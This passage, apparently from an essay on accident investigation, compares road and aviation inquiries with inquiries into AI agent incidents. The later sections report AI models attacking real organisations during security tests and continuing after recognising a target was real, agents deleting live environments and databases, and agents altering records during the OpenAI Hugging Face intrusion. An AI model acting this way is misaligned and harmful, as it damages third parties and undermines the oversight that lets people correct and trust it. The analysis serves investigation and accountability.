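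The Volvo also had forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber told investigators that their radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not rank competing commands. Uber solved both problems after the crash.

Volvo simulated what its equipment would have done, using 20 versions of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. With no response from the driver, the car missed her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In most cases the car did not need to stop, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

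These results may overstate how well Volvo's equipment would have performed, because Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. According to the NTSB, the equipment could slow the car by at most 28 mph when braking for a pedestrian, which would have left this car travelling at about 15 mph. But a British research centre, Thatcham Research, then re-created the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal. The board concluded only that the equipment might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

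Uber also simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This shows that the later software could handle this crash, which Uber's engineers had by then studied closely.

#### The operator

An inward-facing camera recorded Vasquez looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked there 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash. The last glance began six seconds before impact and lasted about five seconds. Records from the streaming service Hulu showed that her personal phone had been playing a television programme throughout the trip.

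A driver watching the road would probably have avoided the collision. In a test under the same lighting, a police officer could see a colleague dressed like Herzberg from 637 feet. The "competent and careful" driver in UN Regulation 157, who takes 1.15 seconds to react, needs about 180 feet to stop from 44 mph. Such a driver could have started to react as late as three seconds before impact, more than two seconds after Herzberg came into clear view. According to Wired, the police calculated that Vasquez could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg.

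It is less certain which screen she was looking at. She told the NTSB that she had been attending to Uber's tablet, but its data showed no interaction. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), her lawyers later said that she was reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the programme played on the other phone. The place where she had put a phone before the trip was out of the camera's view. The streaming log shows that the programme was playing, and the video shows that she looked down, but neither shows what she was looking at. She was neglecting the road in either case, but if work messages distracted her, Uber had a more direct part in her inattention.

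#### The board's wording

The board determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was looking at her personal phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, all resulting from a poor safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

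This ranking does not follow from the counterfactual evidence. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, and the equipment that Uber's system switched off would have prevented it in 17 of 20 simulations. Both failures pass the but-for test or come close, much like the agent's proposal and the clerk's approval in the deletion case. The board can rank the operator first only by giving extra weight to something that does not make her failure more of a cause, such as the fact that she was the last person able to act or that her job was to watch the road.

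Marc Green, a human factors specialist, criticizes the ranking on these grounds in *Death By Uber 4*. He argues that 72 uneventful trips around the same route made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and that naming the operator as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor was inexplicable. "Inevitable" is too strong, because many operators did the same dull work and Uber caught only 18 of them breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. However, Uber rarely checked, so the true number is unknown.

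The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, agreed with the report but added a statement in which he spread the fault more evenly. He wrote "Automation complacency!" about Vasquez's glances at her phone, and again about Uber's decision to remove the second person from each car when testing seemed to be going well.

#### The criminal case

Prosecutors considered whether Uber was criminally liable before the board had finished its investigation. The local county attorney's office had worked with the company, so it passed the decision to neighbouring Yavapai County. In a one-page letter in March 2019, that county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She also warned that the video of the crash probably did not accurately show what had happened, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have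 seen.

Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor said, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer replied that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber put her in the car without a second employee.

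These statements are compatible, because a person can neglect a duty that an employer has made unreasonably hard to perform. The criminal court had only one defendant and had to decide whether her conduct was an offence, so its result is not evidence that Uber contributed less to the death. Uber had already paid settlements to Herzberg's relatives, starting ten days after the crash.

### The argument against naming one cause

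Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that it is misleading to search for *the* cause of an accident. Every event has earlier causes, so an investigator who works backwards has to stop somewhere. In her view, people tend to stop at a familiar failure or at someone they can blame. The organisation then deals with that failure or person but leaves the underlying conditions in place. Hindsight bias makes the operator's mistake look like the obvious place to stop.

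Her method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), treats an accident as a loss of control. Each level of a system, from the machine up to the regulator, is supposed to keep the level below it within safe limits, and needs feedback to do so. The analyst establishes what happened and which hazard was involved, draws this control structure, and examines what each part was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable at the time. The analyst then looks for weaknesses in the structure as a whole, such as missing feedback, and recommends changes. The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash contains enough facts to outline such an analysis.

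| Part of the system | What it should have controlled | Why the control failed |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | the car's path and speed | it lost track of a crossing pedestrian and held back braking |
| Operator | errors by the software | she was alone, looking down, and had no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Uber's managers | operators' attention and the risks of testing | they had no safety division, rarely reviewed the video, and removed the second operator |
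| Arizona | companies' tests on its roads | it required no application when an operator was in the car |
| NHTSA | the safety of testing nationally | companies could choose whether to submit a safety assessment |

The table shows that the operator was the backup for the software but had little backup of her own. A colleague in the next seat might have noticed the phone, as might someone reviewing video of an earlier trip. Uber's cameras had recorded the feedback it needed, but that feedback seldom reached anyone who could act on it. CAST also requires the analyst to explain Uber's decision to use one operator instead of just condemning it. Uber told investigators that a new tablet had made the second person's task simple enough for one operator to do both jobs. That was true of noting the car's errors, but the second person had also been a second observer.

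The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) sorts failures into standard categories, from unsafe acts up to organisational influences, so that analysts can count how often each kind recurs across hundreds of accidents. An AcciMap, devised by Jens Rasmussen, maps the links between decisions at each level, from government down to equipment, in a single accident. Analysts could use HFACS to find out whether poor supervision is common in test fleets, and an AcciMap to trace the links from Arizona's policy to an individual operator on a particular road.

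The NTSB looked at the whole system. Every fact in the table comes from its report, and most of the report's 19 findings concern Uber or government bodies. Leveson's criticism therefore applies more to the inquiry's concluding sentence than to the rest of the inquiry.

Defenders of the probable-cause statement reply that a ranked finding prompts action. If a report lists five levels of failure and treats them equally, everyone can wait for someone else to act. A single probable cause is also easy to report and remember.

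In Tempe, though, the board's recommendations did not follow its ranking of causes. It made six: two to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle authorities and one to Uber. None was addressed to operators. NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA to respond within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) did so on the 86th, so the recommendations got an official answer that did not depend on the probable cause. The ranking did influence news coverage. Four years later, NHPR and Newsday both reported that the board had found Vasquez's failure to be "the main cause".

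A board that wants to set priorities could rank its recommendations by how many deaths each might prevent. Australia's transport safety board already lists contributing factors without choosing a probable cause. The NTSB is legally required to determine a probable cause, but it could at least word that finding to name the operator's failure and the missing safeguards together, since correcting either one could have prevented the death.

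### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Boards can also disagree with one another. On 10 March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed a few minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A sensor that measures the angle of the wings to the oncoming air had given a false reading, which caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots switched off the motor that MCAS was using, but they had left the engines near take-off power, and the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel that does the same job. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

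Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published its final report in December 2022 and attributed the crash to MCAS and the false reading. The NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause, but it objected to the claim that the aircraft was unrecoverable and argued that a crew following the procedures of the time could have regained control. Under Annex 13, a state that receives such comments on its draft must change the report or, if the commenting state wishes, attach the comments. Ethiopia's bureau did not include them, so the NTSB took the unusual step of publishing them itself (NTSB, 2022). According to AIN's *NTSB Cites Major Gaps in Ethiopian Final Report on Max Crash* (2022), the NTSB's complaint was that the report did not sufficiently consider the crew's performance.

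France's board, the BEA, which had read out the recorders, made a similar objection. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, both boards said the report ignored or suppressed information from the two recorders. Some people involved in the inquiry thought the pilots' performance played a greater part than the design.

All three governments had an interest in the findings. Ethiopia owns the airline, and Boeing is American. France has a share in the aircraft's engines through the company Safran, but it is also home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival, so it had little reason to protect Boeing's design. The French objection is therefore stronger evidence than the American one that the report had a gap.

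Several kinds of evidence could have narrowed the dispute. With a complete transcript of the cockpit recording and the flight data, outsiders could check what the pilots had noticed and said when each alarm began. Training records would show what the airline had taught the pilots about MCAS after it caused another 737 MAX to crash in Indonesia five months earlier.

Investigators would need a simulator to test whether a competent crew would have recovered. As in the flight 1549 trials, success by pilots who knew what was coming would prove little, so the test crews would need similar training and would have to face the same alarms without warning. Even then, testing 20 crews would estimate the recovery rate only to within about 22 percentage points. If two of the 20 recovered, the result would support Ethiopia's view that the accident crew had little chance. If 18 recovered, it would support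 the objectors, but a result of ten would not settle the dispute.

The boards also disagreed about why the sensor gave a false reading. In further comments, NTSB (2023) disputed several findings, including Ethiopia's view that electrical faults were the cause. The NTSB thought an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane. This was a more ordinary question of fact, which physical evidence such as the vane itself could have settled.

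No evidence could have settled the wording completely. If nine crews in ten would have recovered, the crew's actions made a difference, but a design that did not depend on a single sensor would have made one too. The NTSB was right that a report on a joint failure should explain what the crew did, because future crews and trainers need to know. Explaining why the pilots left the power high amid several alarms need not excuse Boeing, and would probably reveal more about what the design required of them.

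### The Ford BlueCruise crashes

On 31 March 2026, the NTSB issued its findings on two crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system. The system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph hit a stationary car in San Antonio in February 2024, killing the stationary car's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, killing both of their drivers. The investigators found no sign that the driver or the system braked or steered before either impact.

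In Philadelphia, the NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction "stemming from overreliance on and misuse of" the hands-free system. The contributing factors were the driver's speed and Ford's design, which allowed the system to run far above the speed limit. The board again named the driver first and the company later, but this time it included the machine's influence on the driver in the probable cause. In Tempe, the board's findings called the operator's distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation, but the probable cause left this out. Complacency appeared only among the contributing factors, as something Uber had failed to address.

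A finding of overreliance is a claim about the driver's state of mind, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for speed or alcohol. Someone who drinks and then looks at a phone at 3 a.m. might do so in any car, with or without driver assistance. The car's record of the driver's attention doesn't help much. Ford's camera-based monitor could not distinguish between a driver watching the road and one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. In San Antonio, where the driver had been looking at the car's central screen, brief glances at the road were enough to reset the distraction timer. The log from such a monitor can therefore show "eyes on road" even when the driver has not taken in what is ahead.

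Each crash also allowed a rough substitution test, because a car ahead of the Ford had met the same obstacle moments earlier. In San Antonio, that car's driver changed lanes and got past. In Philadelphia, the driver swerved around the stopped cars but lost control and hit the barriers. An alert person could avoid the stationary vehicles, though not always safely. The comparison is slightly unfair to the Ford drivers, because a car in front can hide an obstacle until it moves aside.

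The board found that Ford's data transmissions did not directly report signs of a crash, such as an airbag opening, and that manufacturers could be slow to learn of crashes. No federal rule requires cars to record how partial automation was working. In its recommendations to Ford, NHTSA and the Department of Transportation, the NTSB asked for such a rule, better driver monitoring and changes to BlueCruise. Prosecutors have charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence. The case had no trial date when Newsday reported on the findings in March.

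### Britain's inspectors

Britain has long had no-blame investigators for accidents in the air, at sea and on the railways, but not on the roads. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who would investigate incidents involving automated vehicles. Under the Act, their purpose is to identify and reduce the risks of harm, not to establish blame or liability. They would have powers to enter premises, examine vehicles and require people to supply information, so they would not have to rely on manufacturers to volunteer data.

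Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but ministers have to bring most of it into force through separate regulations. In June 2025 the government set a target of putting the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the inspectors' powers are not yet in force. The same announcement brought forward pilots of driverless taxi services to spring 2026, so a crash like the one in Tempe could happen in Britain before the country has inspectors whose only job is to explain such crashes.

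## How AI agent incidents are investigated now

No accident board covers AI agents. When an agent causes harm, the company that built or ran it usually investigates first, and it may invite outsiders to investigate too. Courts, regulators and legislatures can demand evidence, but they tend to get involved later and to ask different questions.

### Anthropic's review of its own tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then checked its own security tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents across six runs, each involving a Claude model that gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's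 systems.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The test machines, in an environment belonging to a contractor called Irregular, had a live internet connection, although the prompt given to the models described a simulation without internet access.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs because the company's web address matched the fictional target's name. It obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. The model then used a security company's leaked credentials to get into that company's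 systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

A model in a sealed environment can't attack anyone outside it, so the six runs should be compared with the number of runs that actually had an open connection, not with the total of 141,006. Anthropic's July account doesn't include the number of runs with an open connection.

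| Party | What it did or left undone | What a correction would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | its test environment had a live connection, and it gave one fictional target a real company's name | a sealed environment would have prevented all three incidents |
| Anthropic | it told the models they were offline, set no limits on where to search, and neither checked the connection nor watched the runs live | a check before the tests would have revealed the connection |
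| The models | they attacked real systems, and Opus 4.7 continued after recognising one | stopping at the first clear sign would have prevented or limited the harm |

Responsibility for the errors in the first two rows is hard to divide. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, but doesn't explain who specified the network, configured it or was supposed to check it. An investigator would need the companies' messages and the history of the network settings to find out. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular was also investigating, so an account from a company with a different interest may yet appear. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a sensible way to get things fixed but doesn't establish what each company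 contributed to the errors.

In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a mismatch between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend). It reasoned that the models had acted on a false belief that people had given them.

### What Anthropic revised in September

In a September reassessment, Anthropic withdrew much of that reasoning and added a fourth incident. Its first search had relied on an AI agent and had missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering traces for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR had been asked to investigate but had not yet started. In one of the runs, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million traces, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan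 flagged, and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also conceded that what the models wrote did not justify such strong claims about what they believed. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from that model's run, one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated new evidence as real at only about 1% of its actions.

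The second test was a counterfactual replay from just before the model committed to publishing the package. With added signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But the share of replays in which it kept acting outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

So over that range, the model's actions did not depend on the belief it stated. It may still have been unsure whether the target was real, since "might be real" is not certainty, and telling it outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the same route every time. But attacking a target that may well be real is reckless, and Anthropic now says the two faults in the models' conduct were recklessness and biased reasoning.

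Replays of the other runs gave different results. Opus 4.7 proceeded much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so the missing instructions made a difference in that case. The research model's decision to stop had been one of the July account's reasons for optimism, but the model carried on attacking in most replays, so it may have stopped in the original run by chance.

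In another experiment, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since the reminder. This bears on Anthropic's own part in what happened, because in July it thought that a clear statement of scope in the prompt would probably have kept the models off the internet. Since the reminder's effect faded, there is some doubt that such a statement would have worked throughout a run of nearly 1,900 actions. However, the replays began when the model was already close to a harmful act, and a rule given at the start might have kept it from getting that far.

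In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet. This sort of behaviour can therefore occur without an accidental connection, which is a reason to give the models' contribution more weight.

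Anthropic examined the models' training and found no single root cause. It also ran the equivalent of a substitution test by putting newer models in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of those runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. So Mythos 5 was unusually bad, but the situation also led better-behaved models to act harmfully.

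The remedies apply to all three parties. Outside testers who run such models must now check that the environment is sealed before every test, confirm that the task can be solved, and monitor runs as they happen. They must also phrase limits as instructions rather than as descriptions of the environment, which can turn out to be false. Anthropic has added tests for these two faults in the models and more training against them.

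Only Anthropic could have done most of this work, because only Anthropic had the traces and could run the unreleased model. But it also chose the questions, used its own models to imitate the tools' replies, and relied heavily on AI graders. It published the full Mythos 5 trace so that others could build on the analysis, but nobody outside Anthropic can check the other six runs in the same way.

### "User error" and "AI error"

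Many company inquiries reach the public only as a press statement. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported on a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon cloud service in December 2025. According to the newspaper, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, make changes, and the agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, because someone had misconfigured a role and given it wider permissions than intended. It also said the event affected only one cost-reporting service in one region.

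The "user error" and "AI error" accounts conflict less than their labels suggest. The deletion would have been impossible if the role had been narrower, and the wide permissions would have done no harm if the agent had chosen a smaller repair. Both the permissions and the agent's choice pass the but-for test, like the agent's proposal and the clerk's approval in the deletion case, so the finding should include both.

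Amazon's better argument was that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual action. The permissions alone don't prove this substitution claim, because they show only that an engineer could have deleted the environment, not that a competent engineer with the same task would have. To test the claim, an investigator would give the task and the same permissions to several engineers, and to the agent many times, and count the deletions. Amazon's reply included neither a trace of the agent's actions nor an approval record of what the engineer saw. Its remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which would guard against both errors.

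The fullest account of the PocketOS incident came from the customer itself, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in April 2026 that a programming agent had deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The agent, Cursor running a Claude model, was doing routine work in a test environment when it met a problem with credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access key from an unrelated file. The volume held live data, and Railway kept the backups in the same place.

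Three parties contributed to the loss. The agent guessed that the volume belonged only to the test environment. PocketOS had left a key where the agent could access it. According to Crane, the key was meant for managing web addresses but could delete anything. Railway's system carried out the request immediately, without requiring confirmation. Railway's chief executive acknowledged that the agent had used an older interface that lacked the delay applied to deletions elsewhere. The company added the delay and recovered the data.

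Crane's account is first-hand, and Railway's reply confirms its central fact, that the deletion was immediate. But Crane had customers to answer to and had chosen the tools himself, so he had an interest in where the blame fell. He published the agent's written confession that it had guessed instead of checking, but this is no better evidence of the agent's reasons than the Replit agent's claim to have "panicked". No person approved the deletion, so an investigator who looked only for a person involved at the time would have missed the human contribution, which lay entirely in earlier choices about keys, backups and defaults.

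### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited outsiders to study its agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the inquiry. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on site at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published their report ten days later.

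OpenAI defined the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they worked together, whether they hid their actions, and whether the test contributed. The agreement left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI has since described related activity before and after that period.

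These limits matter for attribution because almost everything excluded concerns the company. Investigators who examine only the agents' conduct will find causes there and miss those within the company, just as investigators who examined only a safety driver's glances would have missed Uber's decision to remove the second operator. Only the seventh question, which OpenAI requested, concerned a condition that people had created.

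#### The records

The investigators worked from about 1,300 traces, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. At first they had only about 285 traces, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way can make an attack look like the agents' main activity. When the investigators objected that the sample was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 more traces, chosen by a simpler search, that partly overlapped with the first set.

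To estimate how much of the agents' activity was still missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one back to the run that had produced it. They concluded they had a little over 90% of the activity on the main channel. Most traces had small gaps, partly because the agents' containers had been reset. Agents had also altered some of the records.

The traces had no timestamps for individual actions. This would hardly matter for one agent working alone, because the trace preserves the order of its actions. But when hundreds of agents influence each other, an investigator has to know whether one agent acted before or after reading another's message. The investigators reconstructed approximate times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

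The most serious gap was that the investigators couldn't use the main model, which ran about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant that nobody could replay the model's runs with one thing changed. When Anthropic ran replays of this kind on Mythos 5, they overturned a conclusion based on reading traces.

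#### The AI analysts

Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 traces a day, and many of the traces ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and some of it was wrong. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, which the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of traces that didn't exist.

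The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR found that they often took on the point of view of the agent whose trace they were reading. It saw no specific case of lying, but could not rule out that some analysts had been deliberately misleading. Using a different company's model would have reduced the worry about deliberate deception, but not the ordinary errors. METR defends the method on the grounds that people could not have read so much material in the time available, which is true of the six days it had. An authority that could set its own timetable would have had less need of AI analysts.

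#### The right to redact

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. In return, METR could state whether a removal mattered to its conclusions. METR reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important except where the report noted it. The clearest loss was in quotations from the agents' reasoning. The private version quoted more than 100 passages, and OpenAI limited the public one to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest.

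Readers can therefore trust that METR was free to flag a gap, but they can't judge the missing material themselves. This matters more in some cases than in others. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which studied a different question, disclosed in November 2026 that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### How independent an invited investigator can be

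SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and close social ties to people at the companies, and because companies can revoke any authority it has. An accountant with similar ties to a client would have to withdraw from an audit. The criticism concerns METR's continuing role at Anthropic, but it applies to invited inquiries generally. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, likewise reports widespread questions about the independence of such evaluators and the state of the science they rely on.

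METR has disclosed the social ties, and that it shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies. It took no payment for the OpenAI inquiry but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. Unusually, it also admitted that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions.

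METR is more credible for admitting its conflict of interest, but the admission also makes the arrangement less credible. Readers can take the conflict into account once it is disclosed, but it still exists. The NTSB also relied on Uber's help in the Tempe inquiry, but it didn't need Uber's goodwill to gain access to the next inquiry.

Anthropic has since expanded the access it offers. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. This addresses the complaint that outsiders see too little, but not the complaint about revocable authority.

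Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, argues in a personal capacity that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). An auditor checks a company's claims against an agreed standard, and for the risk of losing control of AI there are neither standard claims nor settled methods of measurement. If Cotra is right, a more independent auditor would still be giving a private opinion. For incident inquiries, this is a reason to publish traces, as Anthropic did with one of them, so that other researchers can dispute the interpretation.

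### Why the model was disposed to act

A replay can show which change would have stopped one run, but it doesn't explain why the model had a propensity, or standing disposition, to act that way. The Austin case involved a similar distinction between the worker's wrong answer and the design that let a single answer release any car in the fleet. Every copy of a model shares its dispositions, so fixing one test environment leaves them in place everywhere else.

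METR proposed a way to study propensities in July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. Companies would log every incident in which an agent acted against its users' or developers' intentions, and outsiders would lead, or at least review, deeper investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 such incidents at four companies.

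The inquiry would have two parts. The first would establish what the model did and under which conditions, how its reasoning developed, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second would look for the behaviour's origin in training. Investigators would search the training data for earlier episodes of the same behaviour and check whether any part of training had rewarded it. In the most thorough version, they would retrain the model without the suspect data and see whether the behaviour disappeared. This applies the but-for test to training instead of to a single step, and it is expensive because each test requires a new model.

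| What METR's proposal asks for | What the inquiry at OpenAI had |
|---|---|
| the ability to run every model involved | no access to the main model |
| complete traces, or the environments themselves | about 1,300 traces, most with small gaps |
| interviews with staff | conversations with nine researchers |
| a search for the origin in training | outside the agreed scope |
| an assessment of the planned repairs | outside the agreed scope |

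METR acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The inquiry at OpenAI was a narrower one, which could describe a disposition but not trace its origin.

As an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which models could cheat to earn rewards. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while the company's public models did nothing as severe. The experiment shows that such training can produce this disposition, but not that it caused the incidents in Anthropic's tests, since many other kinds of training might have the same effect.

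METR's agreed inquiry into those incidents could come closer to the full proposal. The agreement gives METR wide access to traces, including ones from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides can extend it. METR had listed no report on the incidents by 23 November 2026. Its list of updates also omits the OpenAI inquiry, so a report could have been published without being listed.

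### Duties to report an incident

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish. Laws now oblige some developers to tell an authority about certain incidents, though the definitions are narrow.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days at most, 10 after a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 in the Act as adopted |
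| California's SB 53 | developers of the most heavily trained models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | large developers of such models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

EU lawmakers have moved to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for most uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The reporting duty in Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so a postponement would in practice delay it too. A separate article already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

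Article 73 is the most interesting of these rules for an investigator because it makes a causal finding part of the provider's duty. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A 15-day limit prevents it from delaying the report until it is certain. The provider must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

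All three laws would exclude many of the events described so far. California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers death, injury or catastrophic risk, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer. No one has reported an injury from the Anthropic incidents, and a deleted database at a car rental software firm would be unlikely to qualify. Article 73 covers serious harm to property, but a programming agent is not usually a high-risk system under the Act.

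The deadlines also start only when a company learns of an incident. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and the organisations it had managed to reach by the end of July had noticed nothing. A 72-hour limit would not have shortened those seven months. The rules also give developers a reason not to look for incidents, because those who look hardest will have the most to report.

### An accident board for AI

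A report to an authority only starts an inquiry. In the United States, the public inquiry into the Hugging Face attack has so far gone through a Senate hearing and a lawsuit instead. At the subcommittee hearing on 30 September, chairman Josh Hawley said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, also reports that an advocacy group had sued OpenAI the day before, seeking an order to keep its agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit meritless.

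A congressional committee can subpoena evidence, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over records, as the Benavides case did with Tesla. But the suit will be about whether OpenAI broke California's computer-access law, and Hawley's questions at the hearing were about who should pay for damage. A court could answer both without finding out why the agents acted as they did. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wants the government to examine systemic failures to inform regulation, which is closer to what an accident board does.

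A bill before Congress would create a board to review cyber and AI incidents. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported on the bill on 18 November, along with proposals for safeguards on the government's own AI agents. The nearest precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, and the department dismissed its members in January 2025. A new board would need a firmer legal basis as well as a wider remit.

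The inquiry at OpenAI shows which powers are missing:

- **Starting an inquiry and setting its scope.** METR needed OpenAI's consent, and OpenAI fixed the dates. A board could have followed the events back to May, when OpenAI says related behaviour began in training, and could have examined the company's safeguards.
- **Custody of the evidence.** METR could request data but could not retrieve it. A board could have ordered OpenAI to keep the main model in a secure but usable state, so that investigators could run replays.
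- **Compelling testimony and documents.** Nine researchers spoke to METR voluntarily. Nobody had to.
- **Publishing without permission.** A board would still have to protect trade secrets and dangerous technical details, but it would decide what to withhold.

European market surveillance authorities are the closest thing to an independent investigator of AI incidents. Under the AI Act, they can demand documentation for high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, training data and source code. But they are regulators, so an inquiry might require them to judge their own rules.

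A board could also bring in parties with opposed interests. Hugging Face kept its own logs of the attack and published a timeline, which matched METR's traces on when the agents lost access, but that checked only one date. If Hugging Face's engineers had worked alongside OpenAI's, a board could have compared the two sets of records throughout, including where the traces had gaps or agents had altered them.

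## What an agent deployment must record before an incident

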